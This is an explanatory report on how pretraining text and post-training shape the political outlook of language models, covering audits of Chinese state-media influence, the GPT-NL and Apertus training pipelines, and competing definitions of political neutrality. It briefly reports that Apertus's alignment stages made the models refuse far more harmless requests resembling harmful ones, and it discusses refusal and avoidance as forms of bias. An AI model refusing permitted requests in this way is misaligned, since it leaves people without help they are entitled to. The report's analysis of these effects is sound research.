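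The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how large it would be in a model trained on a normal mixture. The order of training may be a weaker objection for a state-built model than for a commercial one. GPT-NL's developers planned to end its training on text they had labelled high-quality, and that label favoured official prose.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Study 4, which was preregistered, tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. The researchers then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language and readers could not tell which answer had originally been in Chinese. Nine research assistants who knew Chinese politics chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to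 its subject. They picked the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on 191 questions about other countries.

A larger version with 828 questions used models instead of people as judges. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap, so greater ability had not removed it. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

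**Study 5** repeated the comparison with 822 real prompts from ChatGPT users and 130 real questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The result was the same. The researchers also read a sample of political conversations in Chinese and found that half of the users wanted text for a school essay or a work task, so some of the slant will presumably end up in documents that carry the user's name.

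These audits are correlational. Chinese text might be friendlier to China for reasons unrelated to scripts, and in study 3 ordinary web pages pushed Llama in the same direction. But the Chinese web is written under censorship, so it doesn't show what people would write without state interference. The audits can't separate the effect of what the state publishes from the effect of what it deletes.

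### Thirty-seven countries

**Study 6** extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Four commercial models answered questions about each country's leaders and institutions in its national language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, as measured by the World Press Freedom Index, the answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than the English ones. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and it mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, though one of the Claude models was an exception in the Chinese comparison. The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, probably because some models avoid judging them.

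For democracies, the countries at the other end of the scale, with the freest press, are more informative. They include Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Estonia. In these countries, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the national language. These governments publish plenty of official text, and commercial models have surely been trained on some of it. Evidently that doesn't make the models' answers favour the government, at least when the training data also includes a critical press.

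The sample does not include the Netherlands or Switzerland. And the developers of a state-built model can choose a very different mix of official and other text from the web mix used to train commercial models.

### Newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by then the paper's models were out of date. The team reran the audits on 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and published the results on a companion site. According to its page *Model Audit*, every model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Messing (2026), a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language, across the original 37 countries and China.

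The reruns replaced the original studies' single judge with panels of up to six judge models, which should make the results less dependent on any one model's scoring. They also differ from the original studies in excluding every question that a model had refused to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If models mainly refuse the most sensitive questions, the results for DeepSeek are based on the milder ones.

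Messing also finds that newer models have memorised far more state-coordinated phrases than older ones, though part of that increase could come from a change of procedure. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the team now searches the whole output for the missing words, rather than only its beginning. The team rescored the older models in the same way, but the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which gave them more chances to produce a match. The newer models were also told to continue the text without comment. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model avoids this problem.

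DeepSeek V4 Pro exposes a weakness in comparing languages. Its Chinese answers about China won only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already very favourable. To compare models with one another, *Cross-Model Audit* uses the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each combination of model and language a score s. The probability that combination i beats combination j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

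On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. A state-built model that favoured its government equally in every language would also show no gap between languages, so tests of such models need to compare them with other models as well as across languages.

### When an institution's text should matter most

Waight and colleagues think this kind of influence can occur without censorship or propaganda. They hypothesise that an institution will affect models most when three conditions hold. The first two are that it produces a lot of a particular kind of content and that it phrases its key ideas consistently, which makes them easy to learn. The third is that its language is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country, so that few other sources compete with the institution's.

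To test the effect of institutional text without propaganda, the team used childhood vaccination schedules, which health authorities publish in a fixed form and other sites copy. The team collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, for the recommended ages.

All three models gave the American answer most often, between 65% and 78% of the time, whatever the language. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 487 recommendations that differ from the American schedule. For these, the models were more likely to give the age in a country's own schedule when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. For GPT-4o, they estimate a probability of 8% for a country with 60% of its language's speakers and 16.8% for a country with 98%.

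This supports the condition about language but hardly tests the other two, because vaccination schedules look much the same everywhere. The effect is also weak in absolute terms. Even in the most exclusive languages, GPT-4o usually failed to give the country's own recommendation, and on these 487 the three models still gave the American age about half to two-thirds of the time. A foreign institution had the most influence on the answers. A Dutch or Danish model that learns mostly from English could absorb American institutional assumptions in the same way, whatever its government publishes.

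A vaccination age is also a fact rather than an opinion. The case shows that routine official text can influence a model's answers, but a model can repeat a ministry's rule without its answers favoring the ministry.

### Official text in a democracy

Nobody appears to have tested the three conditions on official text from a democracy, so any claim about how they apply there is an inference.

Volume is the easiest condition to assess. Official text makes up about 39% of GPT-NL's Dutch text, well above the 24% that Waight and colleagues found for the most affected political keyword in Chinese. But the condition concerns a particular kind of content. Almost all the text on building permits or the rules for filing an objection comes from official documents, while text on rents or asylum also comes from newspapers and a great deal of English material. Training on official text should therefore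 be more likely to affect a model's answers on administrative subjects than on the issues that divide parties.

Administrative and legal prose, with its standard headings and formulas, is also consistent, but it mostly repeats a way of deciding rather than a particular decision. Courts ask whether a measure is proportionate both when they uphold the government's policy and when they strike it down. Such text could teach a model to treat every dispute as a question of competence and procedure without making it more favourable to the cabinet. Decision letters may be different, because an authority that writes to a citizen nearly always defends its own decision. Of all official text, these letters are probably the most likely to encourage deference to government.

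Parliamentary debate may well fail the condition of consistent phrasing, because government and opposition often have rival names for the same tax or the same group of migrants. The speakers share some assumptions, such as that parliament should settle the matter, and a model could pick those up. But unlike a hundred newspapers printing the same script, a debate gives the model no single line to repeat.

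The two main cases differ on the language condition. Dutch text is scarce compared with English, and few of its sources are outside the Netherlands and Belgium, so official text has little competition in Dutch. Swiss federal documents are mainly in German, French and Italian, and would compete with text from three larger neighbours. Only Romansh is a purely Swiss language. Even if Apertus's developers had included the collection of Swiss official text they left out, the conditions would imply a weaker effect than in the Netherlands. For languages such as Maltese, the most influential institution might be the EU, through its translations.

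China's government fills the web with its own text and removes criticism, while democratic governments only publish. Study 6 suggests that this difference matters. But a developer can reduce the share of other views without censorship, as the GPT-NL team did by leaving out forums and most of the Dutch web. Newspapers are the main counterweight to institutional text in the model's training data.

Given these conditions, Dutch official text is most likely to give a model an institutional framing and least likely to give it a partisan leaning. The likelihood of deference to government falls between the two and would depend on how much of the text consists of authorities justifying themselves.

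### Experiments on parliamentary and legal text

The closest experiment on parliamentary text is *Llama meets EU* (2024). The study turned speeches by members of different groups in the European Parliament, including the centre-right European People's Party and the Greens, into questions and answers. It fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama Chat, Meta's conversational model, on each group's speeches. It then gave each copy EUandI, a voting advice questionnaire for European elections, and compared its answers with the group's own. The copies moved toward the positions of the groups whose speeches they were trained on. Parliamentary speech from one side can therefore shift a model's answers, but the study did not include a copy trained on the whole debate, as GPT-NL was.

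*ParliaBench* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on parliamentary speeches made them better at writing new ones. Across 27,560 generated speeches, the training strongly affected measures of political authenticity, such as fit with the speaker's party. But learning to imitate politicians need not change the answers a model gives when nobody asks it to play one.

For law, the nearest work is *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025). It introduces a method for finding the documents in a pretraining corpus that relate to US Supreme Court cases and rating their political leaning. A model's answers about the cases can then be compared with both those documents and public opinion surveys. This could help trace the influence of training text on a finished model, but it does not involve training a model on court judgments.

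There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a model on statutes, rulings or administrative documents and then measured its political outlook. The European Commission trained Mixtral on such text but did not measure the model's opinions. Researchers could follow the design of study 3 and train one copy of an open base model on Dutch council papers and rulings, another on newspaper articles about the same subjects, and a third on ordinary Dutch web text. GPT-NL's public corpus contains more than enough official text for the first copy.

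## How post-training adds or replaces an outlook

Post-training can hide part of the effect of the pretraining text, as it did in the Llama experiment with Chinese state news. It can also add an outlook through the people or models that write and rank the example answers.

### Base models and the assistants built from them

Researchers can see the effect of post-training by giving the same political statements to a base model and to the assistant made from it. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) did this with four base models and five instruction-tuned ones from three open model families (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral). They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 89 statements came from the World Values Survey and a popular online test, and each also had a paraphrase and a version rewritten to express the opposite view. They presented every version in ten ways, ran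 each combination three times, and used a classifier to sort the 88,110 responses into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated.

For the statements of each political side, the researchers subtracted the share of responses that disagreed from the share that agreed. They combined the two results, B_left and B_right, into one score:

score = (B_right − B_left) / 2.

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Then B_left is 0.4, B_right is −0.2, and the score is −0.3.

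The base models all scored around zero, and in all three families the instruction-tuned versions scored further left. None of the eleven models was clearly on the right. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and the most left-leaning models were well short of the left end of the scale.

A base model that scores near zero isn't necessarily moderate, because a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite also scores zero. The base version of the smaller Llama model leaned moderately left when the researchers asked for its "opinion" and strongly right when they told it to "please respond". The researchers also discarded about a third of all responses because the classifier was unsure of them, and the estimates for the base models were much less certain than the others. Post-training may therefore have given these models a leaning, or made them consistently express one that the base models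 expressed erratically. The study comparing training corpora with models' stances found a strong correlation for most base models too, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

One of the three families, Falcon, was built by the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. The Falcon assistant's left-leaning outlook is hard to explain by that government's influence. It more likely came from the post-training data or from the web text used in pretraining, although the study did not test this.

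### How the Apertus team sorted the questions

Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed Apertus, began post-training its first version with supervised fine-tuning on 4,184,087 examples. Only 226 of these, about one in 18,500, dealt with the Swiss AI Charter, the team's list of eleven principles for the model's answers. Most of the rest taught the model to answer general questions, solve equations, write code and use many languages. If the charter influenced the model much, it probably did so through the next stage, preference alignment, in which developers train a model toward answers that score well.

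The team wanted to score answers to controversial prompts by a different standard from the rest. It reasoned that on most topics, people agree that a good answer is correct and helpful, but that the available scoring models don't reflect what a particular population values on moral and political questions. The team therefore had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate each prompt's ideological sensitivity from 0 to 3. The instructions gave examples for each level, such as a question about the capital of France for 0 and one about the most ethical way to address income inequality for 3. After adding prompts from two other collections to the controversial group, the team had 380,537 uncontroversial prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

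The team checked the method against 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. Qwen3-32B matched the labels 73% of the time, and the three other models matched them 71% to 72% of the time. The volunteers often disagreed about what was controversial. They were unanimous on only 52% of the items, and any two agreed 66% of the time, so a model could hardly have done much better.

The errors still matter because the sorting determined which standard applied. If Qwen3-32B misclassified a political question as technical, a general-purpose scoring model rated the answers without using the charter. Even the examples in the instructions are debatable. They list the causes of inflation as a topic of minimal sensitivity, though parties regularly blame different causes, from government spending to company profits. The sensitive group also included more than politics. Its published examples include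 a question about how a conflict involving Russia could end, but also one about thoughts of self-harm and a request to spread misleading claims about vaccines.

### Candidates and judge

For each prompt, the team collected answers from two versions of Meta's Llama and three of Qwen, plus ten from the fine-tuned Apertus itself. On controversial prompts, it gave the Llama and Qwen models descriptions of people, drawn from a collection of 200,000, and told them to reflect the person's background and worldview in their answers. It also used a persona based on the charter. The personas should have widened the range of opinions beyond the usual answers of Llama and Qwen.

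Qwen3-32B was also the judge model for the controversial prompts. It received the full charter with each answer and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The team averaged the nine possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so an even split between 6 and 7 would give a score of 6.5. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them.

It is uncertain how well this judge applies the charter. The team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several steps, for instance by adding wrong facts, contradictions, typos or irrelevant material, and checked whether the judge's scores followed the known order of quality. This tests whether the judge notices a bad answer, but none of the suggested changes made an answer more partisan. The test could therefore have missed a judge that gave high scores to fluent, well-organised answers favouring one party. The team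 also surveyed Swiss residents about the charter, but the residents rated its principles, not the answers that the judge preferred.

### From scores to training

The team trained Apertus on these scores with a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). It first converts each score into a rank among the model's own answers. For a prompt x and an answer y with score R(x, y), the quantile reward is

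R_q(x, y) = (number of reference answers that score no higher than y) / n.

The ten reference answers (n = 10) are the ones that Apertus produced before this stage. An answer that scores at least as well as seven of them has a quantile reward of 0.7. The absolute score no longer matters, so even if all ten answers are poor, the best of them gets 1.0.

Training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the prompts and answers:

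loss = [R_q(x, y) − β · log Z − β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]²,

where Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1).

- **π_θ(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y after the prompt x.
- **π_ref(y|x)** is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to the same answer before this stage. The logarithm of the ratio is positive if the answer has become likelier and negative if it has become less likely.
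- **β** is a penalty that holds the model close to its earlier version. A larger β means smaller changes.
- **Z** keeps the probabilities of all possible answers adding up to one. It has this simple form because the ranks of the model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The team set β to 5 and divided it by the number of tokens in the answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. The loss is zero when

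log(π_θ / π_ref) = R_q / β − log Z,

so the right-hand side is the target for each answer. With β at 0.03, log Z is about 29.8, and the targets are as follows.

| Rank among the ten reference answers | Target log-ratio | Target probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3.5 | 33 times as high |
| 0.9 | +0.2 | 1.2 times as high |
| 0.8 | −3.2 | 1/24 as high |
| 0.7 | −6.5 | 1/660 as high |

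Only answers ranked above about 0.89 are supposed to become more likely, and even an answer better than two-thirds of what Apertus already produced is supposed to become much less likely. The changes are less drastic per token. A penalty of 0.03 corresponds to an answer of about 167 tokens, and raising each token's probability by only about 2% multiplies the whole answer's probability by 33. These changes are targets, and a short training run with small steps will only partly achieve them.

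The best-ranked answers therefore determine where the model moves, so their source matters. On uncontroversial prompts, the team chose two answers from each set for training. One had scored higher than all ten of Apertus's own answers, so it must have come from Llama or Qwen. The other had scored worse than most of Apertus's answers. On controversial prompts, the same formula gives a rank of 1.0 to any outside answer that the judge puts above all ten of Apertus's.

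The Swiss team wrote the standard, but American and Chinese models wrote many of the candidate answers, and a Chinese model judged which ones met it. A public model could therefore take part of its outlook from the companies behind those models without any of them having a role in the project. The charter limits the judging model's discretion but can't settle every case. To decide whether an answer about Taiwan is balanced, for example, the judging model also has to rely on what it learned in its own training.

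No one knows how much of this reaches the finished model. A fair test would be to train copies of Apertus with the same charter and candidates but with judges from different countries, and then compare the copies' political answers. Without such a test, we can't rule out that a leaning in Apertus that resembles Qwen's comes from the web text both models were trained on.

The team also included a summary of the charter in its recommended system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation. An operator who writes a different prompt removes the summary's influence, but the charter's influence through training remains.

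### What Apertus 1.5 changed

The developers replaced most of this procedure in the current version. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,707,851 text examples for fine-tuning, 88 of them about the charter. That is about one in 42,000, less than half the earlier share.

Other companies' models wrote or rewrote many of the examples. The team used models from Google and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax to generate worked reasoning for some of the mathematics and instruction-following examples. In a collection of multilingual conversations from the EuroLLM project, the assistant sometimes gave its name as EuroLLM, so the team had models from OpenAI, MiniMax and Alibaba rewrite the answers, with instructions to answer as Apertus. The team used 286,000 of the non-English conversations.

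This shows how a trait of one model can unintentionally get into another's training data. A wrong name is easy to find and remove, but a habit of presenting state intervention as the sensible default, or as a last resort, would be spread thinly over thousands of answers, and a word search would not find it. The repair also replaced text from a publicly funded European model with text from American and Chinese companies.

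The next stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards based on results a computer can check, such as whether a solution is correct or a program passes its tests. This stage did not use a judge model to choose between opinions.

For preference alignment, the team replaced QRPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The team also stopped sorting prompts by controversy. In the main part of this stage, which both models went through, Apertus generated 8 or 12 answers to each prompt, and Qwen3.6-27B scored them for helpfulness alone. The team then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Since all the answers came from Apertus, Qwen could influence the outcome only through its scores.

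The larger model first went through a round in which other models had far more influence. Twenty-four models answered every prompt, and Qwen3-235B scored the answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team again paired the best answer with the worst, producing 245,898 pairs.

| Models | Number of models | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
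| Qwen | 12 | 76.3% | 13.8% |
| Mistral | 6 | 19.7% | 22.5% |
| EuroLLM | 3 | 2.5% | 39.9% |
| SmolLM3, Phi-4-mini and Trinity Nano | 3 | 1.5% | 23.8% |

Training therefore pushed the Swiss model mainly toward Qwen's answers, and away from EuroLLM's more often than any other family's. Size explains much of this. The smallest EuroLLM model, with 1.7 billion parameters, supplied almost all of that family's rejected answers, while the most successful Qwen models are over a hundred times larger. But the judge was one of the 24 candidates, and its own answers made up 21.6% of the preferred ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that it favoured its own answers.

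The scoring instructions fit questions of fact better than political ones. On the honesty scale, a correct, confident answer gets 5 points and one that declines to answer gets 3. Whether rents should be capped has no correct answer, so a judge has to rely on its own assumptions about what a good answer would be. Most of the prompts were about code, mathematics, science and formatting. Political questions were probably a small minority, but the judge no longer scored answers to them against the charter.

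### The charter as a final step

The team used the charter in a separate last stage, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Apertus first answers a prompt. Qwen3.6-27B then receives the answer and the charter, and writes one or two sentences on how to follow the charter more closely. A fixed copy of Apertus receives the prompt with this feedback and computes a probability for each token of the original answer. The model in training, which receives only the prompt, adjusts its own probabilities toward those of the copy, so it learns to answer as if it had received the feedback.

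The stage used 8,354 English prompts about safety and took two hours. The team had also tried PRISM, which includes conversations about values and controversial subjects, but the safety prompts raised the charter score most. The charter training therefore concentrated on harmful or risky requests and had no equivalent to the first version's 72,698 controversial prompts.

Training Apertus to follow the charter did not strictly require an outside judge. When the model criticised its own answers, it followed the charter better after training, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% for the version trained with Qwen's feedback. But self-criticism lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen. That would have been a fairly small loss in exchange for independence from a foreign judge, although a model that criticises itself may also confirm any leaning it already has.

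Xu and colleagues measured how well the model followed the charter after each stage.

| After this stage | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 33.4% | 41.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 50.9% |
| Preference alignment | 56.8% | 72.2% |
| Charter stage | 66.7% | left out |

In the smaller model, general preference alignment raised the charter score by 22.5 points, and the charter stage raised it by 9.9. The larger model gained 9 points from reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded results such as correct solutions and working code. The charter stage also raised the smaller model's result on AlpacaEval, a general test of chat quality, by 10 points. Much of what the charter score measures is apparently ordinary answer quality, as expected from a charter that begins with clear writing and sound reasoning, so a score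 of 72% does not show that the model's outlook is 72% neutral or Swiss.

The 70-billion-parameter model was released without the charter stage, which had made it worse at mathematics in early trials. The developers later traced the problem to an inconsistent tokenizer setting. Once this was corrected, the stage raised the charter score by 2.4%. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, nevertheless describes the charter as containing "the alignment principles that govern the responses of the models". That is only loosely true of the larger model, which trained on the 88 charter examples and on the preferences of Qwen models that had not been given the charter.

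Post-training changed how the models handled sensitive subjects. Preference alignment raised the larger model's score on BBQ, a test of reliance on social stereotypes, from 68.1 to 80.5 (higher is better). The alignment stages also made both models refuse far more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Neither result shows a partisan leaning, but an outlook from pretraining would have to persist through changes of this size to appear in the models' answers.

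### GPT-NL and models with a foreign base

The Dutch team relied on people for at least part of its post-training. Pairs of annotators produced roughly 10,000 examples, which would be free of a teacher model's influence if the annotators wrote without one. At ordinary lengths, these examples would make up only a few million of the 170 million fine-tuning tokens. Most of the text therefore probably came from other sources, which matter more for the model's outlook.

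TNO trains GPT-NL from scratch so that it doesn't inherit text of unclear origin, copyright problems or personal data from an existing model. These reasons are legal, but training from scratch also prevents GPT-NL from inheriting another model's outlook through its parameters. GPT-NL could still inherit one through example answers. Apertus also started from scratch, but its developers trained it on large amounts of text generated by other companies' models.

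Other public projects start from a company's model. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen, and the European Commission's translators started from Mixtral. This saves the cost of pretraining, but the public body has no say in most of the model's training data. If the project starts from a version already trained as an assistant, it also inherits the company's choices about what makes a good answer.

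Further training can change some of this. It changed Llama's answers about China, but in that case the training text was also about China. If a ministry further trains a foreign model on the ministry's own documents, the model's answers about abortion or gun ownership may stay close to the original model's.

Public models can pass on an outlook in the same way. According to EPFL, the Apertus team has released Apertus Mini, a suite of 16 compact models, to demonstrate distillation and other ways of making models smaller. In distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce the output of a larger one. Any leaning Apertus took from Qwen's preferences could reach these models, and their users would have to trace it back through Apertus to Qwen.

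## What neutrality is taken to mean

Post-training steers a model toward an alignment target, a written or implied standard of good answers. For political questions, that standard is usually some form of neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Few people would object to that definition, but it doesn't specify what a model should answer.

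In a hypothetical country without a national minimum wage, 60% of people want one. Two parties agree with them, the governing party is opposed, and a fourth would leave pay to unions and employers. One user asks a public model whether the country should have a minimum wage, and another asks it to write the case against one. What counts as a neutral response to each request depends on how neutrality is defined.

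| Meaning of neutrality | "Should we have a national minimum wage?" | "Write the case against one" |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to take a side | No answer, or only facts about current law | No answer |
| Covering all sides evenly | The main arguments for and against | The case against, as strong as the case for would be |
| Matching public opinion | Yes in about six answers out of ten | No clear guidance |
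| Giving each party's view on request | Four party positions, or "Which party's view?" | The governing party's case |
| Following constitutional values | Workers have a right to fair pay, but the means are open | A case against the statute, but not against fair pay |

### Declining to take a side

A model can refuse to answer, or it can say something related without answering, such as "Unions and employers currently negotiate pay," which Fisher and colleagues call avoidance. Both are safe, and a refusal treats every viewpoint alike, but neither helps the user much.

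Attempts at neutrality can also bias the debate. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current share is 30%. Some readers will take that reply as an endorsement of the current share. Fisher and colleagues also argue that inaction favours the stronger side. In the imaginary country, silence helps the governing party because the law is already what the party wants.

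Some evaluators treat refusal as a form of bias. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards of Forum AI, a company that evaluates models. Under these standards, a model is neutral if it argues a position on request, but not if it refuses.

A requirement to be balanced can lead people to avoid a subject. The Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe it led many stations to avoid such issues.

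### Covering all sides evenly

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) turns this idea into a score. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 American topics, with five versions of each that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, then scores the answers on five axes of bias. If a user asks why the government lets greedy bosses pay starvation wages, an answer could fail on each axis as follows:

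- **User invalidation:** it dismisses the user's view, for instance by putting "starvation wages" in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** it joins in and calls employers thieves.
- **Personal political expression:** it presents support for a minimum wage as its own opinion.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** it describes the hardship of low pay but omits the possible loss of jobs, although the user did not ask for only one side.
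- **Political refusal:** it declines to discuss pay policy without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst results for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

Four of the five axes mainly concern how the model treats the user and whether it speaks for itself. Only asymmetric coverage concerns the choice of arguments, and to score it the grader has to know which arguments are missing. An institutionally framed answer that reduces the minimum wage to a question of statutory basis and proportionality might pass on all five. OpenAI also wrote the standard and built the grader and the models being tested.

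*Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's rubric, which measures balance between answers. A judge model compares the response to a request for one side with the response to the matching request for the other, so two equally one-sided essays can pass. It also scores each response for refusal and hedging. If a model writes a confident case for the minimum wage but fills the case against it with caveats, the difference in hedging shows the tilt.

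Forum AI's experts concluded that the right standard for neutrality depends on the type of question. A "should" question needs a balanced answer, while a question with a false premise needs a correction that doesn't overcorrect. Two experts applied these rules independently, and their agreement on whether answers were neutral was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply the rules fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

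Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, leave the judgement to people who disagree about the issue. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer y to a prompt x. The researchers first exclude every answer that another answer could beat with one side at no cost to the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer is then

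y* = the answer in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

Without the first step, an answer that both sides detested equally would count as neutral.

To test the definition, the team had 7,434 Americans each rate four answers. The prompts covered 20 issues, including a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour. On the approval scale, 0 means strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means agreement.

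| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph of equal length. They were the neutral choice on 60% of the issues, more than any other type of answer. But their score of 0.68 is only mild approval, and Claude's ordinary answers scored nearly as high. Balanced answers were also much less popular on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers on their own side. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

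In an earlier version of the definition, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), the test was whether people would say that an answer "fairly includes their perspective". Fairness seems easier to achieve than approval. In the experiment, agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average when a balanced answer replaced a one-sided one.

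An answer can receive equal approval and still influence people. After reading an answer about the minimum wage from Google's Gemini, one participant wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before." Stray and colleagues accept such effects, because a model that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold relevant facts.

### Matching public opinion

If a model in the imaginary country matched public opinion, it would favour a minimum wage about 60% of the time. Each user would still get a one-sided answer, and the proportions would change with the polls. Many researchers compare models with opinion surveys, but Stray and colleagues point out that these researchers don't argue that the distribution of opinion is neutral.

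Public opinion could instead determine which positions an answer includes. Under one rule that Stray and colleagues discuss, an answer with room for k positions must represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With room for four positions, the threshold is a quarter, so the answer could omit a view held by 10% of people, however good its arguments.

The GPT-NL team faced a similar problem when it collected training text. In August 2024 it sent 24 invitations to Dutch experts on representation and discrimination. Seven people came to Utrecht, four on 12 September and three on 19 September, for unpaid sessions of two and a half hours. Four team members attended each session. The guests worked at universities, research institutes and the consultancy Deloitte, but did not speak for their employers.

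Baten, Blok and colleagues (2025) report that the team first asked whether good representation meant describing the Netherlands as it is, as statistics suggest it will be, or as it should be. The experts advised against predicting the future or aiming for an ideal country. They recommended representing the present-day Netherlands, but did not agree on what a good representation of it was.

The experts also saw a conflict between quality and representation. Developers usually regard social media text as low quality, but leaving it all out can distort the picture of opinion in Dutch society. Filtering out street language could leave a model unable to recognise how some groups speak. The finished corpus contains almost no forum text, so it has much of the gap they warned about.

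To decide which groups needed attention, the team started from the grounds on which Dutch law forbids discrimination. Political conviction is one of these, but it is missing from the team's own list, which covers gender, age, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, disability and social class. Political orientation came up in the discussion as a possible addition. The experts disagreed about whether to use such a list at all, because it could help the team understand its data but could also reduce people to categories and overlook those who belong to several groups. They added that text written by members of a group differs from text about that group.

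The experts suggested simple measurement methods, such as classifying texts by topic and counting which words occur near the names of groups, followed by tests of the trained model. They were wary of corrections because swapping pronouns can produce false sentences, and removing antisemitic texts could leave a model less able to explain the Holocaust. They suggested several criteria for when a model is good enough, including that users know what it is suitable for and that it is better than existing models. They agreed that no model is free of bias and urged the team to publish its choices and keep the text it filtered out.

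The team had limited success following this advice. It approached organisations for text by and about minorities, but often the rights were scattered or the collections fell below its minimum of 10 million words. It also struggled to reach a diverse group with a survey for the fine-tuning examples. Baten and colleagues expect GPT-NL to be biased too, and announced a bias benchmark and an evaluation with outside groups.

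### Giving each party's view on request

Parties offer a ready-made list of political positions. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues trained a model to state each Swiss party's view. They used about 100,000 comments that candidates for the national parliament wrote for Smartvote, a voting advice questionnaire, in 2015, 2019 and 2023.

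Each training example named a party, a language and a policy question. The preferred answer was a comment from a candidate of that party, and the rejected answer came from a candidate of another party, on the same question and in the same language. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to reduce

loss = L_SFT + λ · L_OR, with L_OR = −log σ(log(odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x))).

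L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty for the preferred comment y_w, and λ sets the weight of the second term. An answer's odds are its probability divided by the probability of not giving it. σ converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. L_OR is 0.69 if the preferred comment and the rejected comment y_l have equal odds, and falls to 0.22 if the preferred one has four times the odds of the other. Each comment would be the right answer under its own party's name, so neither is better in general.

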